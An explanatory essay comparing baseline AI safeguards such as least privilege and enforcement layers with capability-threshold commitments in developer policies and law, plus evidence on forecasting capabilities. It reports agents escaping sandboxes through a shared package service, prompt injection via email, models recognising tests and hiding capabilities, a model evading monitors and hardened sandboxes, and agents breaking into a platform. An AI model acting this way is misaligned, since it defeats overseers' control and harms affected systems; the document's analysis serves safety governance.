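# AI safeguards that hold at any capability level, compared with safeguards triggered by capability thresholds

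## What are the two ways of deciding when an AI system needs safeguards?

An AI safeguard is a measure that prevents or reduces harm from an AI system. Developers and governments have two ways of deciding when a system needs one. They can test or forecast the system's capabilities and add safeguards once it reaches a level they set in advance. Or they can apply safeguards from the start, choosing ones that should work equally well however capable the system becomes. The choice matters because AI models improve quickly, and a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this year's.

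### Models, agents and safeguards

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run or retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of the day, so the frontier moves as models improve. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by editing files or sending messages.

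A capability is something a model can do when people prompt it well and give it suitable tools, even if it doesn't usually do it. For example, a model that declines to write malicious code may still be able to write it.

Safeguards work at different points in the system. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring tracks a running system and raises an alarm or stops it. Isolation, or sandboxing, lets an agent reach other systems only through checked channels. Permissions set which tools and data the agent may use, and security for the weights keeps thieves from copying the model and training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues list a drawback for most of these safeguards. Filters need extra computing power and fail against some attacks, human reviewers are slow and tend to trust automated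 systems too much, and isolation prevents an agent from doing some useful work.

To compare the two approaches, suppose a company has an office agent that reads incoming mail and pays the invoices it finds. The agent might misread an amount. A stranger might send an email with hidden instructions to pay the stranger's account. Or the model might work against its owners, even though nobody intended it to.

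### Adding safeguards at a threshold

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A promise or duty of the form "if a model reaches this capability, then these safeguards apply" is a threshold-triggered commitment, which much of the literature calls an if-then commitment.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. The developer of such a model may deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot manage this should neither deploy the model nor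 keep it.

For the office agent, the commitment might be that if the model can carry out a payment fraud from start to finish without human help, a second person must check every payment. Until then, the company uses lighter checks. This approach is attractive because the company doesn't pay for protection against an ability the model lacks.

Safeguards triggered by capability thresholds depend on knowing what a model can do. People use tests called capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, a developer might build a mock company with fake accounts and see whether the model can steal from it. If the model fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have asked badly. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance with better prompts, further training or more tools. Another problem is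 evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Developers can allow for some of this error with a safety buffer, a gap between the capability level that triggers safeguards and the level they judge dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that a buffer is useful in practice because most tests are easier than the real task. A poor score therefore suggests that the model is well short of the dangerous level, but a good score doesn't settle whether the model has reached it. With a buffer, safeguards start when tests suggest that the model is fairly near that level.

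### Building controls in from the start

A capability-independent safeguard is a control whose protection should not weaken as the model improves, provided its stated assumptions hold. To use one, the company looks at the agent's job and ignores its test scores. The office agent has to read mail and pay known suppliers, but it doesn't need to add new suppliers, change account settings or open the payroll. Under the rule of least privilege, a program or agent gets only the access its current task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's access should change as the task does. For example, the office agent doesn't need the payment tool while it is only sorting mail.

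An enforcement layer outside the model has to hold the agent to these limits. This layer is the software, hardware and people that check and carry out the agent's requests. In the process described in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), the model proposes an action, and a monitor outside the model compares it with the authority that people have granted and checks where the instruction came from. The monitor then permits the action, narrows it or passes it to a human. A request to pay £150 could fail the check on origin if the instruction came from a stranger's email, even if £150 is well within the agent's limit.

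The enforcement layer can represent each right as a permission token, an unforgeable grant of that right alone, and check the token outside the model. Computer-security writers call such a token a "capability", which is unrelated to a model's capabilities. An agent with a token for paying approved suppliers but none for adding suppliers cannot add one, however good its arguments are.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) contrasts withholding a tool from a model with training or instructing the model not to misuse it. Training and instructions lower the probability of misuse, but an attacker can try to raise it. An agent without the tool cannot misuse it, though it may find another way to the same end.

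Permissions also do not stop an agent from using a permitted function wrongly. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes agents running on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that enforces permission tokens. The tokens determine which functions an agent may call, but not whether a given call is correct, so an agent allowed to approve invoices can approve a false one without any check detecting it. Splitting a tool into smaller functions limits the damage but does not eliminate it.

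When a mistake passes every check, the company can rely on reversibility, meaning how fully and how easily people can undo an action and its consequences. It could hold each payment for a day so that anyone in the office can cancel it. It has no similar remedy once a confidential email has gone out. The restrictions and the delay are the company's baseline safeguards if it applies them equally to every agent of this kind, without waiting for any finding about capability.

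### What happens to a safeguard when the model improves

Suppose the company now swaps in a much abler model and leaves everything else alone. Its safeguards will not all fare the same.

Some safeguards will weaken as AI systems become more capable. For example, a clerk might approve an AI agent's payments after reading its explanations. This works while the explanations are simple and the mistakes are obvious. A more capable model may reconcile hundreds of accounts by a method the clerk cannot follow, which would make the clerk's approval a formality. AI developers face a similar problem. They increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

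Other safeguards stay equally strong as the AI system becomes more capable. If the bank password is kept in the enforcement layer and was never given to the agent, better reasoning won't reveal it. This holds only if the password is hard to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), counted 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second. A short password therefore weakens as the attacker gains resources, while a long random one stays equally strong against any attacker who can only guess.

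Monitoring can improve when better models do it. A new model that screens payments may catch fraud that the old one missed. But the agent it monitors has improved too, so the company is safer only if the monitor has improved more. If both are copies of the same model, they may also share blind spots. A company that upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor is probably less safe than before.

### The assumptions behind "stays level"

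A safeguard holds at every capability level only under certain conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that a security guarantee requires an explicit policy, a well-defined set of trusted components, and correct enforcement that checks every protected action. Under these conditions, tightening the rules never allows an action they already forbade, whichever model the agent uses. For a company with an office agent, the conditions amount to three assumptions.

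A safeguard can hold at any capability level only if its enforcement layer has no exploitable flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a systematic attack on many protection mechanisms may be logically impossible. The attacker then has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. A more capable model should find any such mistake sooner. A control with an undiscovered flaw can seem to hold at any capability level for years and then fail completely.

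**The checks cover every channel.** The company may lock down the payment tool but forget that the agent can still email a convincing request to the accounts department. Channels opened for a harmless purpose are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports a case in which agents in separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages and used it to communicate with one another and reach the wider internet.

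Limits on an agent's permissions work only if people do not widen them. A clerk who is tired of confirming payments may raise the agent's limit from £200 to £20,000, which weakens the safeguard without any attack. I can't reliably estimate how likely this is, but the better the agent works, the more its owners will want to hand over to it.

 Huawei Cloud's advice on one popular agent framework cautions companies against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

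### Where the two approaches came from

Building limits into a system is the much older approach. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote when many people had begun to share one computer, and they wanted to let each user do some things and not others. In their airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats, while only the boarding agent may also print the passenger list. They noted that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and a misdirected AI office agent fits that description well.

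Their paper offers eight design principles. One is least privilege, which is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. Several others bear on the assumptions above. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small enough for people to inspect line by line, which makes flaws in the enforcement layer less likely. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object, so that no channel goes uncovered. "Psychological acceptability" means making controls easy enough that people apply them routinely and correctly. None of these principles requires estimating how clever the user is. The paper describes them as warnings rather than absolute rules, and reports that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all ended in unauthorised access.

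The threshold approach took its present form in 2023. That September, METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. Anthropic had published the first version of its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to scale outpaces its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

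METR hoped that such policies would suit people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared AI would get a halt if dangerous capabilities appeared, and those who thought the worry premature could otherwise carry on. This argument depended on the evaluations being sufficiently accurate. METR also expected voluntary commitments alone to be too weak to contain the risks, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

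### Most regimes use both

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve include deployment safeguards, eleven cover security for model weights, and nine contain capability thresholds. The three without thresholds are Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. These counts don't measure how strong any company's baseline safeguards are, because many of the protections at the other nine companies begin only at a threshold.

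Guidance on agents leans further towards a baseline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reviews frameworks from Singapore, the United States and China and finds that they treat least privilege as a baseline security requirement for agents, though not yet as enforceable regulation. It also recommends capability evaluations for agents, and thresholds that an agent must meet before deployment. The company with the office agent could combine both approaches by restricting payments to known suppliers from the first day and adding a second reviewer if the next model turned out to be good at fraud.

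## How does a threshold-triggered commitment work?

Under a threshold-triggered commitment, a developer works out how a model could cause severe harm, sets a capability threshold, tests whether the model has reached it, and then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or stop work on it.

Three companies' policies cover most of the variation in how developers make threshold-triggered commitments. OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

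### From a threat to a threshold

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, how, and what they would need from the AI. OpenAI considers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability if there is a plausible route to such a harm, if tests can measure the capability, and if people could not have done the same thing with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research.

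One drawback of the measurement condition is that a capability nobody can test for cannot trigger any safeguards. OpenAI keeps a separate research list of capabilities that need more study and have no thresholds of their own yet, such as carrying out a long attack without human direction.

The threshold describes a dangerous ability in words, usually by how much the model would help someone. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology, "High", if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself once people connect it to laboratory equipment. Anthropic has a similar pair, but a model reaches its upper threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading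 specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. Google DeepMind's threshold is met if help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would be significant but not severe.

So a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly" also leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

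AI research is probably the hardest area to set a threshold for, because the danger lies more in the pace of progress than in any single task. OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's is either a doubling of the rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation, or models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind has one level for when AI substantially accelerates AI progress, and a higher one for when models can do the work of any Google team that improves AI.

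Anthropic reworded its threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July wording clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant.

### From test scores to a finding

Nobody can safely test the dangerous act, so developers test for parts of it. For biological weapons, OpenAI checks whether a model can supply sensitive information about each stage, from the idea to the release, and whether it can order materials online. Most of its routine tests run automatically, and the company decides in advance what score on each one counts as a warning. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower work such as laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives the model the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound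 on the model's ability, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold", which should trigger an alert if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If the alert is triggered but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the threshold. This makes the threshold a weaker constraint than a fixed one, but a fixed threshold would keep triggering false alerts if the tests turn out to be easier than the real task.

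People then decide what the scores mean. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads the results and either concludes whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more evidence. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being risky anyway.

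All three companies judge their own models. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report mainly when the report covers models past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

### Safeguards and the decision to go ahead

The requirements that a threshold triggers vary by company. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

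OpenAI staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard and report how well the safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, further tests or stronger protection. Limits on the model's access count as one kind of evidence, since a developer may argue that restricted permissions would prevent a misaligned model from causing the harm. A threshold-triggered commitment can therefore call for the same controls that other developers would build in from the start.

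Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level of capability. For misuse by outsiders, it requires safeguards on the model's behaviour only before external release, though securing the weights matters earlier. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large internal deployments can also be dangerous when a model reaches a critical level in AI research, so the company reviews safety cases for those too.

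Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls for each "AI Safety Level", or ASL. The company found these lists too rigid for future models, so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. Since February 2026 it has also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic no longer wants to promise a pause that less careful rivals could exploit. For example, to address the risk of models helping people make novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, and meeting it would probably require security that could withstand well-resourced attackers.

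The table compares the three policies on the main points.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Areas with thresholds | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
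| Alarm | Preset scores on automated tests | No fixed level | Alert thresholds |
| Rule on pausing | Halt development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Delay if clearly in the lead, or if rivals have stronger safeguards; otherwise optional | No separate rule; remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Allowance for rivals | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, under conditions | Plans kept separate from industry recommendations | May count similar public models when judging added risk |

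Anthropic has no threshold for help with cyberattacks, so a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level in that area without reaching a corresponding one at Anthropic. The last row covers how rivals affect each company's commitments. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but its commitments to delay a model depend on how close those rivals are and how strong their safeguards are.

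### How far below the dangerous level should the alarm sit?

Developers test at intervals, and safeguards take time to build, so a threshold set at the dangerous capability level would trigger the safeguards too late. A safety buffer below that level allows for these delays, and its size can be found with a short calculation.

Suppose that ability doubles every d months, that tests come every e months, and that the safeguards take b months to build. In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level just after a test. The developer finds out e months later, and the safeguards are ready b months after that. Over those e + b months, ability doubles (e + b)/d times, which multiplies it by 2^((e + b)/d). If ability is to stay within the dangerous level until the safeguards are ready, the alarm must sit at this fraction of that level:

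2^(−(e + b)/d)

Suppose ability doubles every four months, tests run every three months, and safeguards take five months to build. In the worst case, eight months pass between ability crossing the alarm level and the safeguards being ready. Ability doubles twice in that time, so the alarm must be set at one quarter of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every two months instead, it doubles four times, and the alarm must be set at one sixteenth.

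An alarm that low will go off for many models that are far from dangerous. The developer can set the alarm higher by testing more often or by building safeguards ahead of time. In the faster example, continuous testing would raise it to a little under one fifth of the dangerous level, and having the safeguards ready would raise it to about one third. Preparing the safeguards early helps more here because building them takes longer than the gap between tests.

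The calculation assumes that ability grows steadily, that tests measure it accurately, and that "twice as able" is a meaningful comparison. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If tests reveal only half of a model's real ability, the developer should halve the alarm level again.

Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of this kind, a sixfold gap in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the gap, and that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

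A buffer set as a fixed ratio of effective compute also runs out sooner as progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same buffer lasts just under five months.

Google DeepMind allows for this by testing more often or adjusting its alerts when progress outpaces the buffer. However, it defines the alert by the time until the next assessment (e in the formula) and does not mention b. This definition is adequate only if the safeguards are nearly ready when the alert is triggered.

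### Three kinds of trigger

A developer can act because it cannot rule out a capability, has found it, or expects it soon. There has been a prominent case of each.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model could do so. Under the rules it had adopted in October 2024, the company needed a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. With this kind of trigger, safeguards apply even when tests are inconclusive, but the company may restrict a harmless model.

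OpenAI's Astra model went through two of these stages in 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, whereas it had placed its previous models at High. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection for the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

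By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

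This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because Astra did more or less what the threshold describes. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions.

The release depended on a judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on filters, account checks and monitoring to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

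It is also unclear how much the threshold itself slowed Astra down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Astra results and a separate incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in. After the Astra announcement, it stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let other work on the model continue. Whether that satisfies an instruction to halt development until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards depends on when one considers them specified.

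OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It was still writing a framework for this. If OpenAI adopts the idea, a large part of its safety work will begin with the training run rather than after a finding about capability.

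The third kind of trigger is a forecast. Anthropic's AI research threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then used for AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

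Forecasts give the longest warning, but outsiders have the least evidence to check them against. Several duties in Anthropic's policy, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as models that cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic's declaration rests on models that do not exist yet, so the policy leaves unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable. For this threshold, Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development, search the logs for signs of sabotage or theft, and publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer, none of which has to wait for the expected model.

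### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn these policies into duties, though they mostly leave the thresholds to the developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Each violation carries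 a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Neither law specifies where a developer must set a threshold. A developer could satisfy either law with a weak framework, as long as the framework covered the required topics and the developer followed it.

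The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code is more specific about the procedure. Signatories must define levels of risk in terms of capability, including at least one level that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest level reached so far. They must leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code therefore requires the buffer and forecast used in the calculation above, but does not set a value for either.

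The Code also names the risks to cover, which has changed what companies document. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the California law and the EU Code. It includes risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework the year before, saying it did not meet the criteria for severe harm.

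### The case for thresholds

The main argument for thresholds is that they keep the burden of safeguards in proportion to the risk. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the use it monitors. It also warns that the checks on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including work that has little to do with cybersecurity. Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security for the weights of models that help with cyberattacks, because it expects automated defence to reduce the damage from a theft and thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much.

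The saving shrinks as more models reach the thresholds. A company whose models are all at High in cybersecurity has to pay for the safeguards on all of them, so waiting no longer saves it much.

Thresholds can also work as deadlines. Companies often put product launches ahead of a general promise to improve safety, but they give staff and money to a safeguard they need before they can release their next model. The best evidence is the filters Anthropic built for ASL-3. In October 2024, before any of its models had triggered the safeguards, Anthropic published plans for four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, filters that screen prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of finished answers, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Its teams were already building them. Seven months later the company activated ASL-3 with such filters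 in place, and it now promises to maintain or improve them.

Anthropic counts this pressure to build safeguards as a past success of its policy. The order of events supports that claim, and so does the filters' focus on the chemical and biological uses that the threshold described. But Anthropic is assessing its own policy, and it might have built similar filters anyway to avoid a scandal or satisfy customers. There is good evidence that the threshold shaped the work and set its timing, but weaker evidence that the filters would not exist without it.

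Thresholds may also help governments, which cannot follow every model in detail but can act on a short statement that one has reached a dangerous level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay the model. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to the public that safeguards have not dealt with.

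The signal would be more useful if companies used the same scale, because officials now need to know which company called a model "critical" to understand the label. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's "Critical" means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. To reach Google DeepMind's "critical" level, a model only has to help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm at a severe scale.

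## How well do evaluations and forecasts predict what a model can do?

A threshold-triggered commitment protects people only if the developer learns of a dangerous ability before someone uses it. The record is mixed. Forecasters have predicted several benchmark scores a year ahead to within a few points. But most forecasters in one group expected models to reach a virology result after 2030, and a model had reached it by April 2025. Another group expected about five times as many laboratory novices to succeed with AI's help as actually did.

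Evaluations and forecasts can fail in four ways. A developer may mispredict a model's scores before training it, and human forecasters may misjudge the pace of progress. A test may fail to show what the finished model can do, and a high score may be a poor predictor of real harm.

### Can developers predict scores before training?

Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses. The most widely used form is

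loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because no one can predict text perfectly. The researchers fit E and the other constants to the losses of the small models, then use the formula to estimate the loss of a large one.

Capability thresholds describe tasks, though, and success at a task can change much more abruptly than loss. Suppose a task has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If its success rate on each step rises to 99%, it finishes about 90% of the time.

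Tests that score only whole tasks can barely detect progress at lower levels of skill. When a model's success rate per step rises from 50% to 70%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 0.1% to just under 3%. A tester who ran the task ten times would probably see only failures at both levels. The model's loss would show the improvement because it averages over a huge number of small predictions. This example assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't correct its mistakes, so an agent that checks its own work would do better.

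In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often task scores improve predictably as a model's loss improves. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. They also compared two studies that used some of the same tasks and training texts. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but climbed steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices, so a trend found in one laboratory may not hold in another.

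A team at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy (Q) directly from training compute (C):

−ln Q = A/C^α

The researchers fitted the two constants, A and α, separately for each of twelve benchmarks, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems.

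The two findings are compatible because the Apple team kept its training data and methods fixed, whereas a company usually changes both between models. The team also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from its fits, because those scores were too noisy. Its method therefore can't forecast an ability until it has begun to show, and a developer would want warning of a dangerous ability before then. The forecasts also extended only a factor of 6.7 in compute, which would cover about ten months if compute grew ninefold a year, the rate in Anthropic's example for effective compute.

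California's main legal duties also depend partly on compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score that developers can realistically get from a given amount of initial training compute. They drew a line that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against the next generation of models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In maths, newer models kept exceeding the line, so the same compute limit will correspond to greater maths ability next year than it does this year.

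One likely reason is that models can improve after their initial training, and a forecast based on that training alone leaves out these gains. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later refinement and from letting models use more computing power while they answer.

Researchers may have caused some past failures of prediction by tuning their small models too little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that very small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. They could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256. Most researchers never search that widely. Better tuning should improve predictions of loss, but small errors still add up when developers extend the curve to larger models,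 and developers would still have to predict task performance from loss.

### Can a small test reveal a rare behaviour?

Developers also have to predict what a finished model will do once millions of people use it. If it gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a million requests would produce about a hundred harmful answers.

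In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to estimate the risk of rare harmful outputs. For each request, they measured the probability of a harmful output, which can be tiny without being zero. They then fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest requests on a logarithmic scale and extended it to estimate the risk of the worst request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

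A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the method a developer might have seen no harmful answers and concluded that the risk was zero. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. In the main misuse experiments, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The method assumes that requests in real use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it as it improves. Their largest extrapolations covered a thousandfold increase in requests. A company that tests a few thousand requests and then serves billions would have to extrapolate much further.

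### How good have human forecasters been?

In the case most relevant to biological thresholds, most forecasters expected AI to reach a capability years later than it did. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

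The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. By these estimates, the risk was about to rise fivefold, yet most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists for at least five years.

An older tournament had a similar result. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. But they overestimated how soon cheap green hydrogen and carbon capture would arrive, so they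 had no general bias towards predicting slow progress. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

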